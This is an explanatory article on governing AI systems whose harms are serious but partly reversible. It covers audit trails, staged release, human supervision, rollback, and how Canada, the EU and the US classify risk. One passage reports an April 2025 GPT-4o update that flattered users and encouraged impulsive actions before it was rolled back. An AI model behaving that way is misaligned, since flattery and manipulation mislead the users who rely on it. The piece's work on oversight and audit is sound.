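# Governing orange-zone AI: audit, staged release, human supervision and rollback for systems whose harms are serious but partly reversible

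## What "orange zone" means and what its governance asks for

"Orange zone" technologies can cause moderate to serious harm that is only partly reversible, and they are connected to other systems closely enough for a failure to spread. Alexander Titus, founder of In Vivo Group and of the technology policy newsletter and podcast The Connected Ideas Project, introduced the term in February 2026. He includes AI systems that influence medical, financial or infrastructure decisions. He thinks someone should supervise such systems for as long as they run, which neither a ban nor a one-off approval provides for.

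A hospital tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency is a good example. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that three emergency departments in a single American health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. Several of the paper's authors work for Danaher, which sells the tool. The software uses an arriving patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems to estimate the chances that the patient will need critical care, emergency surgery or a hospital bed. It converts these estimates into a recommended level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and may assign a different level.

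A patient ranked too low in triage may wait while a serious illness gets worse, and one ranked too high takes staff time and space from others, as Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of 27 studies. In the primary-care studies covered by *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, AI tools ranked between 2% and 17.2% of cases too low. None of those studies reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tool.

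Before a hospital switches the tool on, it has to check that the tool works on its own patients. Vendors' figures are a poor guide. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that prediction tools from Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, had lower and more variable accuracy in outside tests than Epic had reported. One way to check is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live cases and staff record its outputs but do not use them. During use, the hospital needs a rule for who makes the final decision when nurse and software disagree, and a record of the disagreement. If the tool ranks one group of patients too low for months, the hospital needs someone to notice, someone with the authority to withdraw it, and someone to go back to the patients who waited too long.

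### Three zones and four questions

Titus set out his scheme in The Connected Ideas Project's *Ep 56*, a short essay of 3 February 2026. He sorts technologies by four questions:

- Severity: how bad is the harm if the system fails?
- Reversibility: how far, how fast and at what cost can the people harmed get back to where they were?
- Coupling: how readily does a failure in one system spread to others?
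- Distribution: how many people have the capability?

Failures of green technologies are mild, recoverable and local. Titus lists software for generating scientific hypotheses, simulations that control nothing physical, and models that need an expert to interpret them. He wants light oversight for these and considers anything heavier wasteful. Red technologies combine severe harm, low reversibility and tight coupling. His examples include capabilities that enable large-scale biological harm, and for these he accepts strict access controls, international coordination and formal approval. The orange zone lies between the two. Besides AI in medical, financial and infrastructure decisions, he includes AI-enabled biological discovery combined with controlled synthesis, autonomous systems in bounded environments, and dual-use tools, which have legitimate uses but can also be misused. A technology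 can change zone as it spreads or gains autonomy, or as institutions get better at containing it.

The scheme is one author's proposal and contains no data or thresholds. Titus does not say how much harm counts as "moderate" or how much recovery counts as "partial". He asserts that most governance failures occur in the orange zone, because people misclassify the risk, but offers no cases or counts to support this. His questions are also unsettled. Three weeks earlier, in The Connected Ideas Project's *Ep 53*, he asked how likely a harm was and used "distribution" to mean who bears the losses and who takes the gains. By February he had dropped likelihood, added coupling, and made distribution a question about access to the capability. He then leaves distribution out of his definitions of the zones.

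Titus's four questions leave out likelihood, so they would give the same colour to a triage tool that fails dangerously once in a hundred visits and one that does so once in ten million. The first tool is far riskier under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, which defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. That definition omits reversibility.

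### The tools and the people who use them

Titus prescribes four groups of tools for the orange zone. The first is instrumentation and auditability. The system keeps an audit trail from which an outsider can reconstruct what it did, which version and data it used, and who approved it. The second is staged deployment and access controls, which let a few people use the system before many do. The third is human supervision. The fourth is pathways for escalation and rollback. Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the authority to restrict or stop the system, and rollback means returning to an earlier version or to working without the system.

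Audit, staged release, human supervision and rollback are all much older than the essay. Financial auditors have long traced figures in the accounts back to a transaction and the person who authorised it. Clinical trials test a new drug on a few people before many, under a protocol that sets in advance when to stop. Software engineers release a new version to a small share of users first and keep the old one ready. Process safety, the discipline of preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in industrial plants, relies on alarms, operators who watch them and rehearsed shutdowns. Titus takes software security as his model.

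Two organisations usually share the work. The provider develops the AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority. Both terms come from the EU AI Act, and the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, reproduces the Act's definitions. Both terms remain in the consolidated text of July 2026, which EduVerse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* follows. In the triage example, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The division matters because the vendor can change the model, while the hospital knows what happened to the patients.

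Human supervision takes two main forms. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The triage nurse is in the loop, because no patient gets a level until the nurse assigns one. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can intervene, as when software blocks suspicious card payments and an analyst can release them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* used both terms in 2019.

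Rollback affects only the decisions a system makes afterwards. Titus's list for the orange zone includes rollback but not repair, which means finding and correcting the decisions the system has already made and compensating the people affected.

### Governance latency

Titus wants these tools so that harmful behaviour can be corrected quickly. In The Connected Ideas Project's *Ep 55*, published a week before the zones essay, he defines governance latency as the time from a system's harmful behaviour to an effective correction. This includes detection latency, which lasts until someone recognises the behaviour, interpretation latency, which lasts until the people responsible agree that it calls for action, and execution latency, which lasts until the remedy is in place. He thinks interpretation is often the longest, because people argue about whether a signal is noise and who may decide, but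 he has no measurements to show this. He proposed latency metrics in *Ep 52*, at the start of the series, but gave no values for them.

A well-documented hospital case gives an idea of the scale of harm. In 2018 Epic released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. When outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had been using it without realising this, because they saw one alert at a time and couldn't judge its error rate across a whole population.

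According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released a revised version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. That was about four years after the first version. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They ran both versions on the same patients in four health systems, and the new one did better in all four. Even so, when its threshold was low enough to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

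A company that runs its own model can roll it back itself, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on a Friday. By Sunday the staff were sure that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction took about four days from the release, but the problem had arguably been visible earlier. Some expert testers had remarked before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI misread this signal and went ahead because its other tests looked good.

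The table matches the tools to the parts of the delay that they should shorten.

| Tool | Part of the delay | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit trail and monitoring | Detection | A log of each recommendation, the nurse's decision and the software version |
| Human supervision | Detection, one case at a time | The nurse overrides a level that looks wrong |
| Escalation pathway | Interpretation | A named doctor has the authority to suspend the tool |
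| Staged deployment | Execution | One department adopts the tool before the others |
| Rollback | Execution | Nurses go back to assigning levels unaided |

Titus links logging to earlier signals, and staged deployment and rollback to faster execution. His remarks on authority imply where escalation fits. He does not say where human supervision fits, and the sepsis case suggests that it detects less than one might hope. Staging limits the number of people harmed by keeping a release small, but a small release also produces fewer cases, so a rare error may take longer to appear.

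*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about AI in robots and other machines, divides the delay differently, into observational, institutional and distributive lags. The distributive lag is the time society takes to adjust to who gains and who loses. The article presents all three as extending the "pacing problem", an established name for law's tendency to trail technology. How fast law and AI capability actually change is a separate, empirical question.

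### Reversing the software and reversing the harm

Titus does not distinguish between two meanings of "partial reversibility": whether the software can be rolled back and whether the harm can be undone. His sorting question concerns the consequences of a failure, but rollback acts only on the software. A hospital could switch off a triage tool in minutes and lose only convenience, but a patient who waited three hours with an undiagnosed bleed may have suffered damage that restoring an earlier version cannot undo.

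Harm can also happen much faster than a system can be corrected. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites literature associating each hour's delay in sepsis treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. Correcting the Epic model took years. Even the four days OpenAI took would have been far too slow for a patient with sepsis, and restoring the old GPT-4o did not help a user who had already acted on bad encouragement.

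Some harms are partly reversible, and these are worth the effort of repair. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for additional care. The algorithm used past health spending to estimate how ill patients were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on others who are equally ill, the algorithm missed many Black patients who should have qualified. Correcting it would improve later selections, but the patients it had already missed would go without the extra care until someone searched the records, found them and offered it. For some, the offer would come too late. The search is possible only if the deployer kept the necessary records, so an organisation that considers only whether it can turn its system off will tend to rate the system as more reversible than it is.

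### Why have a middle class at all

The argument for a middle class is that neither a ban nor simple permission suits these systems. A ban would forfeit their benefits. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises an evaluation in which nurses with an AI triage tool identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster. Ashour and colleagues projected that, under their assumptions, AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but would wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. This trade-off shows why a hospital might want to use the tool and also monitor it.

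Simple permission also fails because a single approval cannot settle how a system will perform everywhere. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's revised model, Wong and colleagues had to set the alert threshold at 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A regulator could approve the model, but someone at each hospital would still have to find the right threshold and keep checking it.

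Titus goes further and criticizes modern governance in general for a binary approach, which is too sweeping because the EU AI Act already has four tiers. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists them as minimal, limited, high and prohibited. The Act permits high-risk systems if they meet a set of requirements, so the law already has a middle ground, although the law firm finds gaps and grey areas in the tiers.

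A middle category is also a convenient place to put every hard case. Anyone who would rather not decide between green and red can choose orange, and Titus encourages this when he writes that most consequential technologies belong there. Emergency departments have had the same problem with their five-level triage scale. Levin and colleagues report that level 3, where patients typically face longer waits, held 48.8% of visits before the triage tool was introduced and 39.7% afterwards, while the combined share of levels 4 and 5 grew from 23.9% to 35.4%. The tool used the estimated chance of admission to tell a 3 from a 4, but the orange zone has no such criterion for separating it from either green or red.

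In The Connected Ideas Project's *Ep 57*, a week after the zones essay, Titus warned of people who push a technology towards red for moral authority, play down risks to keep it green, or present it as a green tool when it sits inside an orange or red process. He did not discuss people using orange to avoid a decision, though his own examples allow it. He lists decision-support systems as green and AI that influences medical decisions as orange. The triage tool fits both descriptions, so its colour depends on who classifies it.

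## Deciding whether a system belongs in the zone

An assessor has to classify a particular use of a system rather than the product itself, because the harm depends on what people do with it. An emergency department's triage tool, for example, can count as green or orange depending on how it is used. Titus makes this point about drug research in an essay for The Connected Ideas Project. A model that picks drug targets inside a regulated pharmaceutical company may be low-risk and easy to correct. The same model may come close to red if its developer releases it openly and others connect it to automated synthesis with weak oversight.

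Canada, the European Union and the United States would each classify a credit-scoring tool differently. Suppose a government programme lends money to people who want to start a business. The tool estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay and shows it to a loan officer as a score.

### Classifying one system step by step

The assessors first write down what the software produces, who sees it, what happens to an applicant with a low score, and how the programme would decide without the tool. "It assists our officers" is too vague a description, because if officers refuse nearly everyone below a certain score, the software is making most of the decisions, whatever the manual says. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation at any point in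 the process, even when the officer makes the final decision.

Next the assessors rate severity and reversibility separately, both from the applicant's side. The programme can reverse a wrongful refusal in an afternoon, but by then the applicant may have lost the lease on a shop or borrowed elsewhere at twice the interest. The assessors also need to ask whether anyone would discover the mistake. A refused applicant rarely knows that the score was wrong, and a lender never learns whether someone it turned away would have repaid, so some harms that are easy to correct stay uncorrected. Since Titus's questions omit likelihood, the assessors should put an estimated error rate and the number of applicants next to the severity rating.

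Tracing coupling means following the data in both directions. If the tool reads a credit bureau's files, an error in a file affects this programme and every other lender that uses the bureau. If several lenders buy the same model, an applicant whom it wrongly scores will get the same refusal from all of them. The first refusal was considered recoverable because the applicant could go to another lender, so the assessors may have to lower the reversibility rating.

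Each rating depends on assumptions, such as that officers overrule bad scores or that an appeal takes two weeks. The assessors record these assumptions, along with any disagreements and anything they don't know, and set a date to review the rating. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page updated in May 2026, suggests more frequent reviews where a system handles many cases, affects many people or works in a fast-changing environment.

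The loan tool belongs in the orange zone on these ratings because a wrongful refusal does moderate harm, the applicant can recover some of the loss, and the tool shares data with other lenders. Software that only reminded loan officers of missing documents would be in the green zone.

### How Canada turns answers into a level

Titus gives no thresholds, but the Canadian government does in its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the fullest official scheme that scores reversibility. Federal departments must complete this questionnaire before they use software to make or support decisions that affect people's rights, privileges or interests. The rule applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to private companies.

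The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, and more points mean more risk.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The department also answers another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, about what it has done to reduce the risk. The tool deducts 15% from the raw risk score only if the department earns at least 80% of these points. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

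Suppose the loan programme's answers add up to a raw score of 95. That is 56% of 169, so the tool is at Level III. The programme also has good paperwork and earns 62 mitigation points. The 80% mark lies at 61.6, so it qualifies for the deduction:

95 × 0.85 = 80.75, and 80.75 ÷ 169 = 48%.

The loan tool is now at Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it would have stayed at Level III. The same deduction lowers raw scores of 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and raw scores of 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III.

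The level determines the department's duties under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The April 2023 text required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a set of proposed amendments, kept that rule and stated it more explicitly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) still describes the rule as binding, but cites the 2023 version. The table follows the proposed amendments, and its reviewer numbers come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Current guides number some of the directive's sections differently from the proposal, so a department should check its duties against the text in force.

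| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
| Explanation | General, published | Also an individual explanation of a refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
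| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Level II the loan programme could let the software refuse applicants by itself. Staff would still check the system's quality and could override it, but nobody would have to review each recommendation or make the final decision. Officers would no longer need recurring technical training, and a less senior official could approve the system. The programme would still need an expert review and have to explain each refusal to the applicant.

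At Levels III and IV, the 2023 text also required plans for recovery and for continuing without the system. This is close to what Titus means by rollback. The 2024 proposal dropped this requirement, although the peer review guide still lists such plans among the documents reviewers should see at those levels.

A department that has prepared carefully arguably deserves lighter requirements, and the deduction gives departments a reason to prepare. But departments earn the points for measures such as keeping an audit trail or documenting a test for bias, and a refused applicant is no better off because the refusal was well documented. The deduction also fits awkwardly with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's own guidance, under which carrying out the measures a level requires does not change the level. Several of those measures, including human override and audit trails, also earn mitigation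 points, which can change the level.

### How little reversibility counts

The Secretariat describes Level IV decisions as irreversible and perpetual in their effects and Level I decisions as easily reversed. The score doesn't guarantee that a system's level will match these descriptions, because the tool adds up points from six areas. A system could score all 52 points for impact, with the worst possible answers on rights, health, duration and reversibility, and still land at Level II with 31% if it scored nothing elsewhere. No real system would score zero in the other five areas, but harm to people can't by itself bring a system to the level at which a human must decide. The system would need at least 35 more points from questions about matters such as data and project management.

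Only one of the 20 questions on impact concerns reversibility. In two published assessments, both made with an earlier version of the questionnaire, "reversible" scored one point and "likely reversible" scored two. If the remaining answers scored three and four, as the sequence suggests, a harm that nobody can undo scored three points more than one that someone can easily undo, which is less than the four points added for a connection to another computer system.

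The Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But it makes under-scoring more likely for risk questions, because departments give unknown risks the lowest available score.

Suppose a system's true raw score is 88, or 52%, which is Level III. The team doesn't yet know whether the system will draw on several data sources or connect to other systems. In the earlier version, these two answers were worth four points each. Leaving both at the lowest option gives 80 points, or 47%, and the system drops to Level II before any deduction for mitigation. Both questions are about coupling, which a team is likely to know least about when it first fills in the form. The department must complete the assessment again before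 launch, which should settle some of the unknowns.

Assessors can score each unknown twice, once with the lowest possible answer and once with the highest. If both totals give the same level, the unknowns do not affect the classification. Otherwise, someone has to find the answers before launch or accept the stricter duties.

Canada's main check on wrong answers is peer review. Reviewers compare the department's answers with its documents and confirm the level. If they find a discrepancy, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with it. But the department chooses the reviewers, and review is required only from Level II up, so a system wrongly scored at Level I instead of Level II never reaches a reviewer who could notice the mistake.

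### What departments have answered

A published assessment from Canada's federal employment department provides an example. The country's Employment Insurance programme has to recalculate benefits when it receives new information about a claim. It has received about 300,000 such updates a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department trained a model to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff could then close the "no change" cases and concentrate on the rest.

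Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave a model for identifying unchanged claims a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, with no deduction, and put it at Level I. The department answered that the effects were reversible, that the claimants were not particularly vulnerable and that the impact on their economic interests was little to none. It said the worst case was the model marking a claim as unchanged when the person is owed more money. The department reported that the model identified unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time, but that figure doesn't show how many of the closed claims should have stayed open.

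The department had to explain on the form why the effects were reversible. It replied that the model would reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload, and it used the same paragraph to justify its answers on rights and on equality. None of this explains how an underpaid claimant would get the money they were owed. The department did plan random manual checks, and officers would recalculate a claim if the claimant asked. But the rules at the time did not require the department to tell claimants about a Level I system, so an underpaid person might have had no reason to ask. The 2024 proposal would require a notice at every level.

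PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows the deduction in use. PSPC, the department that handles federal employees' pay, was building an assistant to help staff work through a backlog of pay cases, and tested it on synthetic data. The assistant's raw score of 54 was reduced to 46 because it had 37 mitigation points, and it was rated Level II. The department rated the effects on people's health and well-being "moderate", explaining that its staff would have less repetitive work and more job satisfaction. It rated the effects on economic interests "little to no impact" and mentioned cost savings. These answers describe hoped-for benefits, mostly to the department and its staff. An assessor thinking about an employee who had been paid the wrong amount might have answered quite differently.

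A third case is the software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor visa applications by complexity and automatically approve some applicants' eligibility. Officers make all refusals. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the department's assessment of the system with Reddit discussions among applicants. The department had rated the system at Level II, with "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms, partly because the software could only approve. One pregnant applicant needed her parents with her for a birth in November, but their visa applications had already been refused. An approval after the birth would reverse the refusal but would be useless to her.

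The Reddit posts can't show how often this happens or whether the software affected any particular case, and only about 5% of them concerned visitor visas. They do suggest that the department rated only what its software could decide, while applicants judged the delay and uncertainty of the whole process. Das and colleagues also note that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, which leaves little room to record such a disagreement.

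Nobody seems to have measured how often departments get the level wrong, or had two teams score the same system independently and compared the results. The best available evidence is the impression of Benoit Deshaies, who helped oversee the scheme at the Treasury Board Secretariat. Kaye (2024) interviewed him for *AI Governance on the Ground*, by which time departments had published 22 assessments. He thought their quality had improved but acknowledged that it varied. Information technology departments had often completed the early ones, and he doubted that technical staff without a background in law or social impacts were equipped to do so.

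### The European list and the American class

The EU AI Act classifies systems mostly by use rather than by a points score. Article 6 gives two routes into the high-risk class. One covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, where European product law already requires an outside body to check the product. The other covers uses listed in Annex III, including assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and triaging emergency patients. The hospital tool is therefore high-risk in Europe regardless of its error rate.

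The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a human has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions, or only prepares for an assessment. These exemptions don't cover systems that profile people. Profiling includes automated analysis of someone's economic situation, so a credit-scoring tool isn't exempt even if its provider calls it "preparatory". The list's entry for credit scoring doesn't include software that detects financial fraud.

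The borders of these exemptions are hard to draw without examples. The Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines by February 2026, and the Commission was still preparing them when it proposed changes to the Act in late 2025. The resulting amendments keep the high-risk class, but the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* allows certain requirements for high-risk products to be limited where other European law protects people at least as well. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, criticises the separate decision to move machinery towards such sector rules and notes that many duties for listed uses now start only on 2 December 2027.

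The Act's definition of risk doesn't mention reversibility, but Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how easily people can correct or reverse a system's outcomes when it decides whether to add a use to the list. Harms to health, safety or fundamental rights can't count as easily reversible. This is stricter than the Canadian questionnaire, where the department judges reversibility for itself. However, the Commission assesses reversibility for a whole category of systems, and providers don't have to assess it when they classify their own products.

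The U.S. Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The interests covered include access to credit. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies.

| Rules | Private bank using the credit tool | Government loan programme using it | Role of reversibility |
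|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Outside the directive | Level I to IV, depending on the answers | One question in the score |
| EU | High-risk | High-risk | Considered when the Commission revises the list |
| US | Outside the memorandum | High-impact if the score is a principal basis for the decision | None in the definition |

Someone refused by a private bank because of a faulty score gets no protection from the Canadian or American scheme, though other lending laws may help. Only the EU covers the same tool in both government and private use. It classifies systems by a list, so a provider can't lower the class by answering a questionnaire optimistically. But the list may omit a harmful use that the Canadian questionnaire would at least make a federal department examine. The American test depends heavily on the words "principal basis". An agency could claim that its officers weigh the score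 along with other things, and this would be hard to check without records of how often they depart from the score.

### Inflation, denial and laundering

Titus warns of three abuses but gives no cases of them: zone inflation (pushing a technology's classification towards red), zone denial (keeping a technology green, often until a failure forces a reclassification) and zone laundering (passing off part of an orange or red process as a green tool).

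Some answers in the Canadian assessments look like denial from the outside. An employment department is rating the risk low on thin reasons when it sees little or no economic impact in a tool that might leave claimants underpaid. The department may not be acting in bad faith, since a tired official with a long form could give the same answers. In either case, the remedy is to have someone outside the project read the reasons.

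Laundering is harder to catch, because each statement in the description may be true. The visa software can't refuse anyone, but it determines which applications take the fast route. The federal AI register that Canada released in November 2025 may encourage this kind of description. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed the entries for all 409 systems in the register and found that they tend to present AI as "reliable tooling" and contain little about human discretion or uncertainty. They studied only the descriptions, so they can't say how many entries conceal a serious decision. Canada's scope rule is a sensible defence, because any tool that contributes to a decision, at any stage, must go through the assessment. The European exemption for preparatory tasks leaves more room for laundering, at least for systems that don't profile people.

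Regulators pay less attention to overstated risk than to understated risk, because they have more to fear from a scandal than from the loss of a useful tool. But overstating risk can also harm people. For example, if a hospital restricts a triage aid as tightly as it would a weapon, patients the aid would have flagged as urgent go on waiting.

People can disagree in good faith about which zone a system belongs in. Titus thinks they often do so because they have different harms in mind. A doctor may be thinking of patients who are dying now, while a security specialist may be thinking of a rare disaster. People who bear the losses also tend to be more cautious than people who expect the profits. He concludes that no single actor should choose the zone. Technical experts should judge how the system can fail, people who know the field should judge the effects, governance bodies should weigh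 the wider risk, and those affected should describe what a failure would do to them. He doesn't expect them to agree. They should state their assumptions and record their disagreements, and someone needs the authority to move the system to another zone later.

This is good advice. Applicants would probably have told the immigration department about weddings and births that can't wait. But Titus doesn't say who decides when the four groups disagree, and a system has to launch under one set of duties. Canada gives the decision to a named senior official, so at least someone is answerable for it. Its scoring, though, gives departments little reason to consult anyone else. Consultation is worth ten of the 77 mitigation points, so a department could consult nobody, earn up to 67 points from its other safeguards and still get the 15% deduction. The employment department reported no consultation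 outside government and lost hardly anything by it.

A workable compromise is for each group to rate severity and reversibility separately before they meet. If the ratings differ by a whole level, the official who signs has to explain in writing why the lower rating is right.

### Should irreversibility be enough?

A simpler rule would replace most of the scoring by requiring people to prevent any harm that nobody can undo, whatever the other ratings. This is appealing because, in the Canadian scoring, low scores for data and project management can mask irreversibility. Monitoring and rollback also don't help the first person harmed, and if that person can't recover, only precautions before launch help.

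Taken literally, the rule against irreversible harm would ban far too many systems. An afternoon lost to a wrong queue number can't be recovered, but that is no reason to ban queueing software. The rule therefore has to account for how severe the harm is. It also has to account for likelihood, because almost any system could contribute to a death through some unlikely chain of events.

Preventing a system's use can also cause irreversible harm. If AI-assisted triage would miss fewer critical illnesses, as Ashour and colleagues projected, a hospital that refuses the tool because its errors are irreversible accepts other errors that are just as permanent and harder to see because they look like ordinary practice. Also, if the answer about reversibility alone could stop a project, the project's staff, who usually fill in the form, would have a strong incentive to tick "likely reversible".

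A narrower version avoids these objections. A harm that is serious, impossible to repair and more than a remote possibility should set a minimum level of care that low scores elsewhere and mitigation points can't reduce. The loan tool would probably not meet this test, since most refused applicants can recover much of what they lost. Its drop to Level II would stand unless the assessors found that every lender used the same model. The triage tool would meet the test. The hospital could still use it, but only after a silent trial and with the nurse making the final decision, however good the hospital's paperwork was.

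## Keeping records that allow an audit

An audit trail is good enough if an outsider can use it to reconstruct a single decision without relying on anyone's memory. Without one, nobody can check the assumption that loan officers overrule bad scores.

Suppose a woman applies for a loan to open a bakery. The tool estimates a 31% chance that she won't repay, and the officer refuses the loan. Eight months later she finds a debt on her credit file that isn't hers, and she complains. An auditor who has never met the officer opens the record, which should look something like this.

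| Field | Entry | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Income, savings, loan requested, unpaid debt of $4,000 | Compare it with the application |
| Data source | Credit bureau file, fetched 3 March, 09:14 | Ask the bureau about the debt |
| Model version | 2.3 | Rerun the same model |
| Configuration | Recommend refusal above 25% | Find out who set the threshold |
| Output | 31%, refusal recommended | Compare it with the rerun |
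| Confidence | Range of 22% to 40% | See whether the officer had reason to doubt the score |
| Reviewer | Officer 118 | Interview the officer |
| Override | No | Count how often officers depart from the score |
| Reason | "High risk score" | See whether the officer considered anything else |
| Time | Opened 10:02:10, closed 10:03:00 | Judge whether the officer could have read the file |
| Outcome | Refused, no appeal within 30 days | Find the applicant if the decision was wrong |

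The bureau confirms that the debt belongs to someone else with the same name. The auditor removes the debt and reruns version 2.3, which now estimates 18%, so the bureau's mistake led to the recommendation. The tool's range began below the threshold, so the officer might have caught the mistake, but the officer closed the file after 50 seconds.

One missing field can spoil the reconstruction. Without the version number, the auditor would have to use the current model and couldn't tell whether the estimate fell because of the corrected debt or a model update. If the data source were missing, the auditor would see the debt but not know whom to ask about it.

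The programme also needs a change record that lists each version and threshold, with the tests it passed and who approved it. Without one, an auditor can find out that the threshold was 25% in March but not who chose it or why.

Figures about the whole system can't replace records of individual decisions, because a tool that is right 95% of the time may still have been wrong about a particular person. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for software that records evidence for each claim as it runs, makes this point about hiring. A rejected candidate needs to know what the system claimed about them and from what source, but if the tool is opaque, an auditor has to piece this together from logs afterwards.

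### Making records hard to alter

People who expect blame for a decision have a motive to edit the record of it. Append-only storage makes this harder by letting staff add entries but not change or delete them. An officer who enters the wrong reason for a decision adds the correction as a new entry, and the original stays. But storage administrators can often switch this protection off.

A hash chain makes tampering detectable even then. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With SHA-256, a common one, the fingerprint is 64 characters long. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one digit gives a completely different one, and finding another text with a matching fingerprint should take an impractical amount of computing. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint of the entry before it:

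fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Suppose the baker's refusal is entry 500 and someone later changes "50 seconds" to "15 minutes". The fingerprint of entry 500 will no longer match the one included in entry 501. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate that fingerprint and every later one. Someone who controls the whole log can do this in moments, so the programme should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a regulator. If the regulator holds the fingerprint of entry 600, any later change to entry 500 will produce a mismatch.

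*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) goes further, proposing to anchor all data flows, decisions and policy settings to a verifiable ledger. It includes no trial to show what the ledger would cost or what problems it would catch.

A matching chain proves that nobody has altered or removed entries up to the last fingerprint stored externally. Later entries can still be altered or removed undetected until the next fingerprint is stored. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when written, that the decision was right, or that every decision was recorded.

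### The ballots missing from the log

An election in California shows how serious a missing log entry can be. After the November 2008 vote, Humboldt County certified a result that left out 197 ballots, according to *Software glitch yields inaccurate election results* (Greenson, 2008) in the Times-Standard. The county counted votes with software from Premier Election Solutions, formerly Diebold. Under certain conditions, the software could delete the first batch of scanned ballots without alerting anyone, according to the California Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Debra Bowen Withdraws State Approval of Premier Voting System* (2009). The audit log contained no trace of the missing batch.

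Volunteers found the missing ballots because they had a second set of records. Princeton CITP's *Election Transparency Project Finds Ballot-Counting Bug* (2008) describes the county's unusual programme of putting scanned images of all its ballots online. The volunteers counted the scans, found 216 more votes than the official count, and traced most of the difference to the deleted batch. The missing ballots would not have changed any race's outcome. The routine check would probably have missed them because, as Zinner (2026) explains in the newsletter article *The Reversal Gap*, California's hand count of 1% of precincts covered only ballots cast at polling places, and these had come by post.

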